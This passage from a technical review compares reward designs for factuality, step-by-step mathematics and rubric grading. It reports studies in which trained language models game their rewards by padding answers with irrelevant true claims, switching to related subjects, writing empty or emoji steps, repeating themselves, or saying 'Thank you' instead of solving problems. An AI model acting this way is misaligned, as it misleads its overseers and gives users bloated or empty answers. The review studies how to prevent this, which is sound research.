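Other teams that trained models on similar rewards found different side effects. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used FActScore as the reward for a 14-billion-parameter model already trained to imitate a stronger model's reasoning. On one set of questions based on Wikipedia, precision rose from 0.53 to 0.65 while recall fell from 0.50 to 0.47. On two other sets, the new model won only about 30 percent of comparisons with the starting model. Li and colleagues attribute such results to excessive caution, because a model that makes fewer claims has fewer chances to be wrong.

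When Li and colleagues added a reward for the number of claims, the two win rates rose to 70.3 and 61.5 percent, whereas Meta's detail term had the opposite effect. The judges may partly explain the difference, since Li and colleagues asked theirs to consider factuality and comprehensiveness, which would favor a longer answer. The starting model also matters: when they applied the FActScore reward to the pretrained model instead, one win rate was 54.7 percent and the other 35.9 percent.

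*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes a third outcome. A model trained on VeriScore gave more superficial, high-level descriptions than one trained on a binary reward, which doesn't rise with each additional true claim. High-level descriptions can stay on the subject and still be less useful than specific ones. A relevance check would pass them, as it might pass the statement that Adil Rami is part of a football squad.

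These results are consistent with how precision is calculated. A model can raise S/T by correcting errors, dropping risky claims or adding safe ones, and the score doesn't distinguish between these strategies. The model's existing tendencies and the other terms in the reward help determine which one it learns.

### The 2026 reproduction

Amatya and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each of five published methods for making models more factual. Besides Meta's method, they tested FLAME and FactAlign, which train on answers collected and rated in advance, and KnowRL and FAITH, which use rewards designed for short questions. They used VeriScore to score the models' answers to 490 biography prompts and 248 prompts from Alpaca-Fact, a set of varied requests for factual information.

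None of the five methods improved substantially on the untrained model. FAITH had the highest precision on biographies, but only because it answered in a few words and made an average of 0.4 supported claims. With irrelevant claims removed, Meta's method raised F1@K on biographies from 0.325 to 0.342, a statistically significant gain but much smaller than the published ones.

A language model labeled each claim as relevant or irrelevant to the prompt. Irrelevant claims no longer counted as supported, although the published counts imply that they still counted toward the total. For the models that wrote long answers, this filter lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 points on Alpaca-Fact.

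For each of these models, between 178 and 223 of the 490 biographies contained at least one filler claim. Amatya and colleagues present the 36 percent share for Meta's method as an example of reward hacking, but that is about 178 biographies, the lowest count among these models.

A comparison with the untrained model is more informative. Subtracting the relevant supported claims from all supported claims gives the average number of filler claims per answer.

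| Model | Filler per biography | Precision lost to filter | Filler per Alpaca-Fact answer | Precision lost to filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 1.4 of 12.0 | 6.8 points | 4.0 of 19.9 | 12.7 points |
| FLAME | 0.9 of 10.6 | 4.4 | 3.7 of 18.2 | 12.1 |
| FactAlign | 1.3 of 11.7 | 5.9 | 3.7 of 18.1 | 11.4 |
| KnowRL | 1.3 of 11.3 | 4.4 | 3.9 of 20.8 | 11.1 |
| Meta's method | 1.1 of 10.1 | 4.1 | 4.4 of 17.6 | 15.3 |

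On biographies, the untrained model wrote the most filler and lost the most precision when the filter removed it, while Meta's method lost the least precision. On Alpaca-Fact the order reversed, and filler made up 25 percent of the supported claims from Meta's method, compared with 20 percent for the untrained model. These figures don't establish that training increased filler overall, but they show that a model can write a lot of it without training on a factuality reward.

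### Paying for filler and learning to write it

Meta's formula rewards filler, because a supported claim adds to S whether or not it addresses the question. Amatya and colleagues also found that biographies with more filler claims received higher rewards on average. This correlation is weaker evidence than the formula, because those biographies might also differ in other ways, such as length.

In one of their examples, a trained model was asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez. It said that it might not have any information about him, explained what garden designers do, named three famous ones, and apologized for knowing nothing about Suarez. VeriScore extracted claims such as "Garden designers consider the soil type when designing gardens". The answer scored 0.93 on the precision term, about what an answer with 14 claims and no errors would get (14/15), while a plain admission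 of ignorance would have scored 0.

Other answers also changed the subject. Asked about a humorist called Shaolin, the model described the Shaolin Temple and earned 0.84. Asked for a biography of Rangi Te Kanawa, it gave facts about the soprano Kiri Te Kanawa and earned 0.67. These answers came from a first training run that left out the judge. The judge preferred the reference answer in each case, so including the judge would have neither raised nor lowered their rewards.

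This reproduction was too small to show whether training on the reward makes a model write more filler. Amatya and colleagues trained for 400 steps, about a tenth of the roughly 3,700 in the original, and updated a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. The model hardly learned to raise its reward, which averaged 0.704 in the first 80 steps and 0.718 in the last 80, so it had little opportunity to learn to add filler.

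Most of the observed changes came before reinforcement learning. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the model declined to answer 81 percent of the time before training. After the first stage of Meta's method, in which the model imitates precise answers, it declined 42 percent of the time, and after reinforcement learning, 41 percent. Precision on biographies was 0.353 after the first stage and 0.342 after the second. The model's habit of offering something instead of saying "I don't know" may therefore come more from the examples than from the reward. But the examples were chosen for their precision, so the model could have learned a preference for safe claims from them.

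A second run included the judge and gave nearly the same results. Filler fell from 4.8 to 4.4 claims per Alpaca-Fact answer and from 1.1 to 1.0 per biography, and the VeriScore results changed by less than two points. Amatya and colleagues found no measurable benefit from the judge at this scale. This doesn't contradict Meta's results, in which the judge raised the win rate by 11 points, because Meta trained for longer, which gave the judge's preferences more time to influence the model.

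The original experiment therefore remains the better evidence that training can increase irrelevant content. Its detail term led to more true claims, a lower win rate and, according to Chen and colleagues, visibly more general statements. It is still unknown how much filler increased. Labeling each claim's relevance before and after a full-length training run would measure this.

### How often the relevance filter is right

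The filler counts depend on a language model's judgments of relevance, and Amatya and colleagues checked those against human judgments. Two of them independently labeled 300 claims without seeing the model's labels. They marked a claim as irrelevant if it was mainly about something else, such as a related person or place, or added detail that the prompt had not requested. On the claims where the two annotators agreed, the filter was right about 99 percent of those it kept but only 55 percent of those it removed.

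The filter therefore lets through very little filler but also removes many relevant claims, so Amatya and colleagues call the precision losses an upper bound. If 55 percent of the removals were correct in every model's answers, the loss from real filler would be roughly 2 to 4 points on biographies and 6 to 8 on Alpaca-Fact. This adjustment is rough because the audit included equal numbers of supported and unsupported claims, and the error rate may differ between them. Still, it shows that the differences between models in the table are hard to interpret. For example, Meta's method lost 2.6 points more than the untrained model on Alpaca-Fact, which a few extra mistakes by the filter could explain.

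Human judgments of relevance are not a firm standard either. The two annotators agreed on 84 percent of the claims they both labeled for relevance, and their agreement corrected for chance was 0.54, where 1 is perfect. They were instructed to choose "irrelevant" when unsure, which tends to make the filter's removals look more justified than they would to a lenient reader.

### Should a factuality score include relevance?

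Song and colleagues deliberately left relevance out of VeriScore. SAFE includes a relevance check, and its designers show why one is needed with the example of an answer about the Eiffel Tower that mentions that the Nile is in Egypt. Song and colleagues report never seeing such behavior in their experiments. When they ran SAFE on five texts, it removed 11 percent of the 211 claims, and they judged 58 percent of those removals to be wrong. The rest were tautologies or fragments that a better extractor would not have produced. The extra steps also make scoring slower and more expensive.

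One of their examples shows how much depends on the definition of relevance. Someone asked what castles looked like when fully furnished and whether any were especially beautiful. A person replied with a link to Castello Maniace in Sicily and mentioned that it was built from 1232 to 1239. SAFE removed the construction dates as irrelevant. Song and colleagues object that the castle is relevant to the question. It is, but the dates don't describe its furnishings or beauty. Under Amatya and colleagues' rules, an annotator could reasonably call the dates unrequested detail.

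The best reply to Song and colleagues is that training changes what models write. Their five texts contained ordinary answers. Models don't usually bring up the Nile in such answers, which is poor evidence about a model rewarded for doing so. The answers about Leon Wildes and Diego Suarez closely resemble the Nile example. Careful extraction doesn't exclude them, because a claim about garden designers and soil can be verified.

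But Song and colleagues' practical objection has held up well. They found that 42 percent of SAFE's removals were justified, and the 2026 audit found 55 percent for a different filter. Both samples are small, but they suggest that relevance filters wrongly discard many claims.

A compromise is to measure relevance separately. *Improving Factuality with Explicit Working Memory* (2024) reports a win rate alongside VeriScore to catch models that give correct but irrelevant statements. Chen and colleagues evaluate their models the same way. A lower factuality score then indicates unsupported claims rather than digressions. But a win rate doesn't show which claims are irrelevant, or even whether irrelevance is the problem.

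A published comparison can report precision and relevance separately because readers can look at both. Reinforcement learning needs a single number for each answer, so the developer has to decide how much weight to give relevance compared with precision. In Meta's experiment, the win rate fell from 51.8 percent to 45.7 percent when the reward for detail increased, even though the judge and its weight stayed the same.

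Amatya and colleagues suggest that future rewards should credit only claims that are both relevant and supported. If such a reward still counted irrelevant claims in the total, ten fillers would lower the first term in the earlier example from 6/11 to 6/21, so padding would reduce the model's reward. The model would also lose credit for relevant background that the filter wrongly rejected, and might learn to leave it out. It could also learn which kinds of irrelevant claims the filter accepts, and an audit of answers written before that training would not reveal them.

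A relevance filter also doesn't discourage very short answers. FAITH wrote only a few words about each person, with fewer than one supported claim per biography. Because its answers were so short, it had a relevance-filtered precision of 0.372, significantly above the untrained model's 0.283. Amatya and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the number of claims and the share of refusals with any relevance-filtered score.

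## Rewarding each correct step in mathematics

Mathematics problems usually have a final answer that a program can check, so developers can reward a model for a correct answer without checking the steps. But that reward doesn't show which steps in a long solution were good, so some developers also reward each correct step. The extra feedback can speed up training. Like a reward for factual claims, though, it encourages padding, because a step can be correct without helping to solve the problem.

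### How step scores become a reward

A process reward model scores each step of a solution. Given the problem and the solution so far, it outputs a number, typically between 0 and 1, that estimates whether the latest step is correct. Developers train it on solutions that have a label for every step. People wrote the labels for PRM800K, a well-known dataset. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) generated labels automatically in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*. They cut each solution off after each step, had another model write eight continuations, and labeled the step correct if at least one continuation reached the right answer.

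*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between labels for a step's correctness and labels for its value. Neither depends on whether the solution needs the step. A redundant step such as "12 is even" easily passes on both, since it is true and does no harm.

In reinforcement learning, the simplest approach is to add up the step scores. A solution whose K steps score r₁ to r_K then earns a total, or return, of

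r₁ + r₂ + … + r_K + wC,

minus a penalty if the model drifts too far from its original behavior. C is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 otherwise, and w is the weight on the final answer. Gao and colleagues set w to 5, so a correct answer was worth 5 points and each step up to 1. At those weights, six redundant steps that score 0.95 each add 5.7 points, more than a correct answer does.

### The 2024 experiment

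Gao and colleagues trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, on questions from the MathInstruct dataset and tested it on MATH, a set of competition problems. The model is far weaker than current ones, so its accuracy figures are mainly of historical interest, but the experiment is still the clearest illustration of the problem.

Before training, the model solved 24.9 percent of the test problems. Training on final answers alone raised this to 30.6 percent. With step scores added to the reward, accuracy fell to 11.2 percent after one pass through the training questions and fell further in later passes. The solutions also became much longer and contained many more steps.

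In a published example, the problem is to find the tenth term of the sequence 1, 3, 9, 15, 25, 35. The trained model's first steps were "Understand pattern", "Find known numbers" and "Establish formula". They scored between 0.96 and 0.98, although none of them contains any mathematics. Later steps were each a single word or an emoji. The reward model gave the emoji 0.20 and the word "nothing" 0.13, but every positive score added to the return, which reached 146.42. Since no step can score above 1, that total requires well over a hundred steps.

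Gao and colleagues describe this behavior as writing correct but unnecessary steps. That is only partly accurate, because an emoji is neither correct nor incorrect, and "Establish formula" is more a heading than a claim. The experiment shows that a model will write more steps if each one adds to its reward. It is weaker evidence about padding with true statements, since the reward model also rewarded steps that contained no claim.

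Gao and colleagues ran a more controlled test, closer to true padding, in which they lengthened finished solutions in three ways. In a problem about sharing out baseball cards, for example, they added empty steps such as "Step done" at the end, repeated a step from the middle, or repeated the sentence "The answer is: 110". When the step scores were summed, the versions with empty steps or repeated middle steps earned far higher returns than the original solution. A repeated step is as correct as the first copy, so a reward model that scores only correctness should score the copy no lower.

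### Sum, mean, minimum and product

Whether adding redundant steps increases the model's reward depends on how the developer combines the step scores. Suppose a solution has three necessary steps, which score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9. The model could add four redundant steps that score 0.95 each, or it could improve its weakest step from 0.8 to 0.95.

| Combined by | Original solution | Four redundant steps added | Weakest step improved |
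|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2.6 | 6.4 | 2.75 |
| Mean | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Minimum | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Product | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.77 |

Any step with a positive score raises the sum, so padding increases it far more than improving the argument does. A redundant step raises the mean only if it scores above the solution's current average, so padding helps weak solutions most, as it does with factual precision. Adding a step can never raise the minimum, and it lowers the product unless the step scores 1.

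A common precaution is to average the step rewards instead of summing them. *rePIRL* (2026) does this when training its reward model, to limit reward hacking. But Gao and colleagues found that averaging did not always work, because repeating the final sentence enough times could still raise a solution's score above the original's. A penalty for each step failed in all three of their tests. A penalty deters padding only if it is larger than the score a padded step earns.

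The minimum and the product have the opposite weakness, because they can reward a model for leaving out necessary steps. Deleting the step that scored 0.8 raises the minimum to 0.9 and the product from 0.65 to 0.81, even if the argument needs that step. The product also penalizes long solutions. If each of thirty steps scores 0.98, their product is 0.55, which is lower than a one-line guess that scores 0.6.

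### Clip and Delta

Gao and colleagues proposed two corrections that keep the sum but stop it from growing with the number of steps. The first, Clip, subtracts a threshold η from each score and replaces any positive result with zero:

cₖ = min(rₖ − η, 0).

With a threshold of 0.85, the example's three steps earn 0, −0.05 and 0. Redundant steps that score 0.95 earn 0, so the total remains −0.05 however many the model adds. If the threshold were 0.97, each redundant step would earn −0.02. At the 0.85 threshold, an emoji that scores 0.20 earns −0.65, so adding nonsense quickly lowers the total. But Clip also penalizes a difficult, necessary step if the reward model's uncertainty brings the step's score below the threshold.

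Delta replaces each score with the difference between that score and the next. The second-to-last step keeps its full score, and the last step gets zero because the reward for the final answer already covers it:

- dₖ = rₖ − rₖ₊₁ for every step before the second-to-last
- dₖ = rₖ for the second-to-last step
- dₖ = 0 for the last step

When these are added up, nearly everything cancels:

(r₁ − r₂) + (r₂ − r₃) + … + (r_{K−2} − r_{K−1}) + r_{K−1} = r₁.

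The example's total is therefore 0.9, the score of its first step. Inserting four redundant steps later in the solution does not change the total. Putting one of them first would raise it to 0.95, but this gain cannot be repeated.

Delta still gives a redundant step some credit. Reinforcement learning judges each step by the sum of the rewards from that step on, and the same cancellation reduces this sum to the step's own score plus the reward for the final answer. A redundant step that scores 0.95 therefore gets slightly more credit than a necessary one that scores 0.8. Applying Clip first removes the difference between steps above the threshold, because it sets all their scores to zero.

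| Reward | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 24.9% |
| Final answers | 30.6% |
| Final answers and step scores | 11.2% (after one pass) |
| Final answers and Clip | 30.3% |
| Final answers and Delta | 30.7% |
| Final answers, Clip and Delta | 31.4% |

The corrections prevented the collapse, but the step scores then added little. Gao and colleagues trained six Qwen models with up to 7 billion parameters. Using step scores with both corrections changed accuracy on MATH by between −0.4 and +0.9 points compared with training on final answers alone. Clip and Delta do not identify redundant steps. They make most redundant steps add nothing to the reward, so the model has no incentive to add them but little incentive to remove them.

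### PURE and the weakest step

Process reward models are more reliable for choosing among finished solutions than for training. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment on MATH in which a process reward model chose among 1,860 solutions to each problem. It reached 78.2 percent accuracy, compared with 72.4 percent for a reward model that judged only whole solutions. They find the advantage less clear in reinforcement learning, where rewarding only outcomes sometimes works better.

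Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, attribute part of this difference to how researchers combine the step scores. Researchers choosing among solutions usually rank each one by its lowest-scoring step, but in reinforcement learning they normally add the scores up. Their method, PURE, uses the lowest score in training too. It gives that score as credit to every step up to and including the lowest-scoring one, and gives later steps no credit.

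One training example, about rotating a complex number, shows the effect on individual steps. The solution had three planning steps, then six calculation steps that included errors. The reward model gave the wrong steps negative scores, but high scores elsewhere outweighed them. When the scores were summed, the first planning step received a credit of +2.54 and the first wrong step −1.07. Training on many such examples teaches a model to plan without attempting the calculation. With PURE's version of the minimum, all nine steps received negative credit, and the first wrong step's was the most negative.

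The sum had this effect in full training runs. One model, asked to evaluate a trigonometric expression, wrote seven steps that named useful identities and ended by recommending that the results be added. It never substituted any numbers. A reader might accept each step as sound advice, but the response contains no solution.

For their main comparison, Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 8,000 problems. The untrained model averaged 39.5 percent across five mathematics benchmarks. When they summed the step scores, training collapsed after 25 updates, and the average was around 30 percent by update 80. When they used the minimum step score instead, the model reached 49.3 percent without using any correct answers in training, slightly better than the 48.3 percent from training on final answers alone.

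Adding correct answers for a tenth of the problems raised the average to 53.3 percent. Almost all of that gain came from one benchmark, AMC23, where accuracy rose from 60.0 to 82.5 percent. On the other four benchmarks, the three methods averaged between 45 and 46 percent. The mixed reward therefore has a clearer advantage in training stability than in accuracy.

PURE approximates the minimum with a weighted average that gives low scores much more weight, so padding can still raise a solution's score slightly. With the published formula and settings, the example with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9 gets 0.84, and adding four steps at 0.95 raises that to 0.88. The gain nearly disappears when a solution contains a step with a clearly negative score, because that step dominates the average.

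### When the model stops reasoning

When the reward didn't include correct answers, even the minimum eventually failed. After 270 updates, the step reward rose while accuracy dropped sharply. The model had begun to write "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. The same thing happened in all of Cheng and colleagues' runs that relied on step scores alone.

They explain that the reward model scores each step using only the problem and the text so far, so the score for a polite remark cannot reflect that nothing will follow it. "Thank you" also contains nothing false that would lower the minimum score. A model can avoid incorrect steps by not attempting the problem, much as a chatbot can avoid false claims by saying almost nothing.

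Other runs also ended with one-step responses, but for a different reason. Cheng and colleagues had compared each response with the average step reward of other responses to the same problem, in a way that penalized responses with more steps. Their software treated a blank line as the boundary between steps. The model learned to stop leaving blank lines, so the reward model scored a whole solution as one step, even though the text still contained a chain of reasoning. In a published example, the model worked at length on the median of a triangle and got √545 instead of the correct 30.

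Rewarding correct final answers prevents the empty responses, since "Thank you" gets no reward, but it doesn't prevent padding. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight on step scores in the mixed reward, training went well for 360 updates. Then the model began producing long, highly repetitive solutions, which the answer checker accepted because they still ended with the right answer. Training collapsed within five updates.

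Cheng and colleagues tried giving these solutions no reward for their final answers. This hardly helped, because the model began repeating itself in different words, which their repetition measure did not detect. They conclude that future process reward models should judge not only correctness but also patterns such as endless repetition. Benchmarks now test whether step-by-step judges can recognize redundant material, but PURE's reward model was not trained to do so.

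### Conditional Reward Modeling

Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, built a reward on the product of step scores. Their method, Conditional Reward Modeling, estimates the probability hₜ that step t puts the right answer out of reach, given that no earlier step has done so. The probability that the whole solution succeeds is then

S = (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − h_T),

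and each step earns log(1 − hₜ). Adding these rewards gives log S, so the total depends on the estimated chance of success. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, presents a similar reward, the logarithm of the probability that a step is correct. The logarithm of a probability is never above zero, so an additional step cannot raise the total.

If the three steps in the earlier example have values of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9 for 1 − h, their rewards add up to −0.43. Adding four redundant steps at 0.95 each lowers the total to −0.64. But a harmless step doesn't put the right answer out of reach, so a perfectly accurate reward model would give it an h of zero and no penalty. Padding lowers the total here only because the reward model's slight uncertainty gives every step a nonzero h, not because the model detects that a step is useless.

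Zhang and colleagues tested the method by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B without access to correct answers. They also measured repetition as the share of a response's two-word or three-word sequences that were duplicates, whichever was larger, on a scale from 0 to 1. With an ordinary process reward model, and with another called PQM that ranks steps against one another, repetition rose almost to 1, and rewards increased while accuracy fell. Training remained stable with Conditional Reward Modeling.

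| Training reward | Accuracy on MATH500 | Accuracy on AIME24 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary step scores | 71.6% | 10.0% |
| PQM | 72.0% | 13.3% |
| PURE, without correct answers | 76.0% | 26.6% |
| Final answers | 76.2% | 30.0% |
| Conditional Reward Modeling | 77.8% | 43.3% |

The repetition score detects only padding that reuses wording. It removes formulas before counting, and a model that made a different true but pointless remark each time would get a low score. The published examples also look more like breakdown than padding. One model, working on an arithmetic sequence, wrote "Sum of the first 9 terms" several times and ended with fragments such as "Let9". Another began a problem about how many residents own various items and drifted into asking for the values of an unrelated function.

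Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the logarithm alone explained their results. When they applied it to the scores of the ordinary process reward model and PQM, the responses became very short in both cases. The formula has the same form as theirs, but these scores do not combine into an estimate of whether the final answer will be right. Having scores that do so therefore seems to matter more than multiplying them.

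Another variant gave each step a reward of 1 − h, without the logarithm. These rewards are positive, so summing them should favor longer responses, but the responses again became very short. The way scores are combined determines which changes to a solution would raise its reward, but the rest of the training procedure influences which of those changes the model learns.

### Results from 2026

A larger reward model did not remove these problems. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of a model with 14 billion parameters. The first learned from human step labels. The second learned without labels, from the probabilities that a language model assigned to "correct" and "incorrect" marks after each step. When they used the scores as a reward in reinforcement learning, the version trained on human labels was prone to rapid reward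 hacking.

Gadetsky and colleagues report that reward hacking still occurred with the unlabeled version, but it was less frequent and usually milder. Training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on this version's scores gave 4 percent higher accuracy than training it on final answers.

Whether a model writes too much or too little can depend on the reward model. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on competition problems using step scores alone. The model earned rewards above 0.9 with accuracy below 4 percent by writing elaborate but flawed reasoning for one reward model and almost nothing for another.

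Padding has also appeared outside mathematics. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) trained a model to critique other models' answers and rewarded it for matching human critiques. A reward based on recall, the share of human points the model covered, led it to write far too many critiques. A more balanced reward worked for longer, but the model eventually repeated identical critiques, and its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell. The remedy was to tell the judge to check for repeated arguments before scoring.

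In October 2026, *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* reported a similar problem in AI agents that edit video. The agents earned step rewards for useful habits such as inspecting the footage and reflecting on their work. After 30 training updates, these rewards kept rising but task success fell. The agents continued to gather evidence and often stopped before committing to a final result. Each inspection might have been reasonable on its own, but together they used up the agents' limited number of actions.

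Phasing out the step rewards between updates 20 and 30 prevented the decline. The agents then averaged 0.568 on three types of task, compared with 0.559 for agents trained only on outcomes. As with Clip and Delta, controlling the step rewards prevented the damage but brought only a small benefit.

Other recent methods make the step reward depend on the final answer. Liu and colleagues describe Posterior-GRPO, which adds a reward for reasoning only if the resulting program works, and PAPO, which uses step scores only to compare correct responses with one another. Under either rule, padding can't make up for a wrong answer. But if the developer adds up the step scores, padding can still raise the reward for a correct answer, because the longer of two correct solutions then has a higher total.

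## Rubric rewards that charge nothing for extra content

Many questions, such as how to treat a cough, have no final answer that a program can check. For these, developers often use a rubric, a list of what a good answer to a particular question should contain. A language model, the grader, decides which items an answer satisfies, and the reward is the share of items the answer satisfies. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) describes an early version in which each item has its own weight.

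A rubric measures whether an answer contains what the reader needs, which factual precision does not. But the usual rubric reward doesn't fall when the answer also includes a lot of unnecessary material.

### Coverage is a form of recall

If item j has weight wⱼ, and sⱼ is 1 when the answer satisfies the item and 0 otherwise, the reward is

Σ wⱼsⱼ / Σ wⱼ.

Suppose someone asks whether allergies can cause a cough and what would help. The rubric has three items:

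- Confirms that allergies can cause coughing (weight 5)
- Names a suitable medicine (weight 3)
- Explains when to see a doctor (weight 2)

A two-sentence answer that confirms the link and suggests an antihistamine scores 8/10. Adding eight sentences about pollen, cats and the history of antihistamines leaves the score at 8/10, even if some of them are false. If one of those sentences explains when to see a doctor, the score rises to 10/10. Extra text can raise this reward but never lower it, so a model that can't see the rubric does best by mentioning everything.

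Rubrics can also list things to avoid, but these items carry much less weight. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, classified 12,956 items from RubricHub, a collection of rubrics that language models wrote. Items that reward the presence of something carried 90.2 percent of the weight, and items that penalize errors or unwanted content carried 8.6 percent. In HealthBench, a medical benchmark whose rubrics physicians wrote, the shares were 76.1 and 22.5 percent.

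Mahmoud and colleagues argue that a rubric can list the facts an answer needs, but not all the ways the answer could be bloated, tangential or subtly wrong. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) takes nearly the opposite view for tasks with many valid answers, where it considers errors easier to list than merits. That may be right about common mistakes, but no list could cover every true but irrelevant statement that an answer about coughs might include.

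Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on medical rubrics with an accurate grader. The model's average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Three much stronger models preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of prompts when they judged with the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4 percent when they judged without them. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07, while conciseness fell by 2.91, relevance by 1.10 and factual correctness by 0.85. The experiment didn't vary the balance of the rubrics, so it doesn't prove that their imbalance caused the decline.

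### How FORK scores an answer

In October 2026, Ryu, Kim and colleagues proposed a reward called FORK in *Eat Your Precision*. It combines coverage with a precision score that counts only sentences that are both necessary and correct.

1. A language model splits the answer into units of about one sentence. It keeps the wording, except where a word like "it" needs replacing, and drops greetings, headings and transitions.
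2. The grader matches each satisfied rubric item to the units that satisfy it. Every item has one credit, which its units share equally, so if four units name a medicine, each gets 1/4. A unit that serves several items adds up its shares.
3. The grader sets a threshold for this particular answer. Units with at least that much credit count as necessary, unless they merely repeat an earlier one.
4. The grader separately judges whether each unit is factually correct. One error makes the whole unit incorrect.
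5. Precision, P, is the share of units that are both necessary and correct.

The threshold varies because some questions need long answers. If someone asks for six symptoms, six sentences may all be useful even though each is worth only 1/6 of a credit.

The reward combines P with the coverage score, R:

(1 + β²)PR / (β²P + R).

With β = 1 this is the harmonic mean, and a higher β gives coverage more weight. The two-sentence answer about coughs has a precision of 1 and a coverage of 0.8, for a reward of 0.89. The eight extra sentences cut its precision to 0.2 and its reward to 0.32. If one of the eight covers the missing item about doctors, the reward is 0.46, whereas adding that sentence alone would have raised the reward to 1.

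Suppose an answer has some good sentences and some bad ones. Adding another sentence changes the three scores as follows:

| Added sentence | Factual precision | Rubric coverage | FORK's precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, and covers a new item | Rises | Rises | Rises |
| True but surplus | Rises | No change | Falls |
| False and surplus | Falls | No change | Falls |

Only factual precision rewards true filler. FORK is close to the reward that Amatya and colleagues suggested, which would credit only claims that are relevant and supported. It also penalizes individual sentences, unlike the relevance term in Meta's experiment, which compares whole answers. One weakness is that FORK's grader judges truth from its own knowledge, without searching for evidence.

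Here, a sentence is "necessary" if it supplies something the rubric requires, whether or not the argument depends on it. If a rubric for Ana's pen problem required only the correct change, her subtraction would earn credit but her multiplication would not, even though the subtraction depends on it.

### What FORK changed

Ryu and colleagues trained the same small Qwen model separately on 12,519 medical and 19,806 science questions from RubricHub. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B graded answers during training, and GPT-5.4 graded them afterwards. For the win rate, GPT-5.4 compared the trained and untrained models' answers without seeing the rubric. These are the medical results:

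| Reward | Coverage | Precision | Win rate | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 22.6% | 46.6% | – | 2,432 |
| Coverage | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.1% | 9,195 |
| Coverage, with two general items added | 37.6% | 27.6% | 4.3% | 8,457 |
| Coverage, with heavier penalties | 36.4% | 24.2% | 8.5% | 9,106 |
| Grader's overall preference | 27.5% | 47.5% | 65.4% | 3,584 |
| FORK (β = 1) | 32.5% | 53.2% | 68.0% | 3,533 |

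The coverage reward nearly quadrupled the length of the answers. In one published example, the model answered a question about allergic coughs, signed off with "Stay well! Qwen", and then repeatedly started again under new headings. In another, it correctly calculated the work done by a force as 2π, then added a "verification" that wrongly called the force conservative, which would make the work zero. It dismissed the contradiction and kept 2π, and the coverage reward did not penalize the false passage.

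The two general items, to include only what is necessary and to be factually correct, hardly helped. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) offers a likely explanation: when a reward adds up separate items, a model can make up for failing one by satisfying others. A long answer fails the necessity item only once, however long it is, and each extra sentence may satisfy another item.

FORK lost about a quarter of the gain in coverage. With β = 1.25, it kept the full gain, with coverage of 35.8 percent and precision of 49.0 percent. On science questions, FORK raised the win rate from 38.6 to 61.5 percent and lowered coverage by one point.

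FORK mostly prevented damage. GPT-5.4 rated its medical answers about as accurate and relevant as the untrained model's and less concise, but they won because they were more complete and safer. Nearly half of their units were still not both necessary and correct. The simpler reward, based on whether the grader preferred the new answer to the untrained model's, had almost the same win rate, so FORK's main advantage over it is better coverage.

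The win rates depend heavily on the judge's instructions. Ryu and colleagues took their main prompt from Mahmoud and colleagues. It instructed the judge to rank a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. With a different prompt, FORK's win rate rose from 68.0 to 84.8 percent. A variant of FORK that used precision criteria written before training rose from 20.7 to 88.6 percent. Ryu and colleagues didn't include the coverage reward in the second test, so its 3.1 percent win rate may partly reflect the first prompt. The evidence that the coverage reward produces bloated answers is stronger, because length can be measured without a judge.

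### How reliable are the judgments of necessity?

Necessity is harder to judge than truth. Ryu and colleagues compared possible training graders with the majority verdict of three stronger models on 40 answers. The grader they chose had a correlation of 0.703 with the majority on factual correctness but only 0.534 on necessity, where no candidate exceeded 0.575. Because of this weakness, they used shared credits instead of asking the grader which units were necessary.

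To test the credits, the researchers deleted units from the 40 answers, starting with those marked unnecessary. Coverage barely changed until 40 percent of the units were gone, but it fell steadily when they deleted units that a direct prompt had marked unnecessary. The credits are therefore better than the prompt at finding text that can be cut without lowering coverage. But the credits come from the rubric, so the test can't show whether a reader would miss the deleted sentences. People didn't check the judgments either, although they did check those of the relevance filter in the reproduction of Meta's experiment.

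### Too many critiques and too many tool calls

Recall rewards have caused similar excess in other tasks. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* reports that a model wrote far too many critiques when its reward used recall to measure how well they matched human critiques. The paper rewarded critiques because models that compare two answers often pick the better one for bad reasons. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave flawed critiques in 26 percent of its correct choices.

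Recall had looked like an excellent measure before models were trained on it. On 49 hand-labeled examples from models that had not trained on recall, the most accurate method tested used recall and identified sound critiques 94 percent of the time, compared with 86 percent for the equivalent method using F1.

The developers switched to F1, but the model eventually repeated identical critiques. They give no figures and don't explain why repetition was rewarded. A precision term can penalize extra material only if the grader recognizes it as extra, and this grader may have counted every copy as a match. Suppose people made two points, and the model writes one critique that matches and two that don't. Its precision is 1/3, its recall 1/2 and its F1 score 0.4, below the 0.5 needed for the reward. If every copy counts, writing the matching critique three more times would raise precision to 4/6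 and F1 to 0.57.

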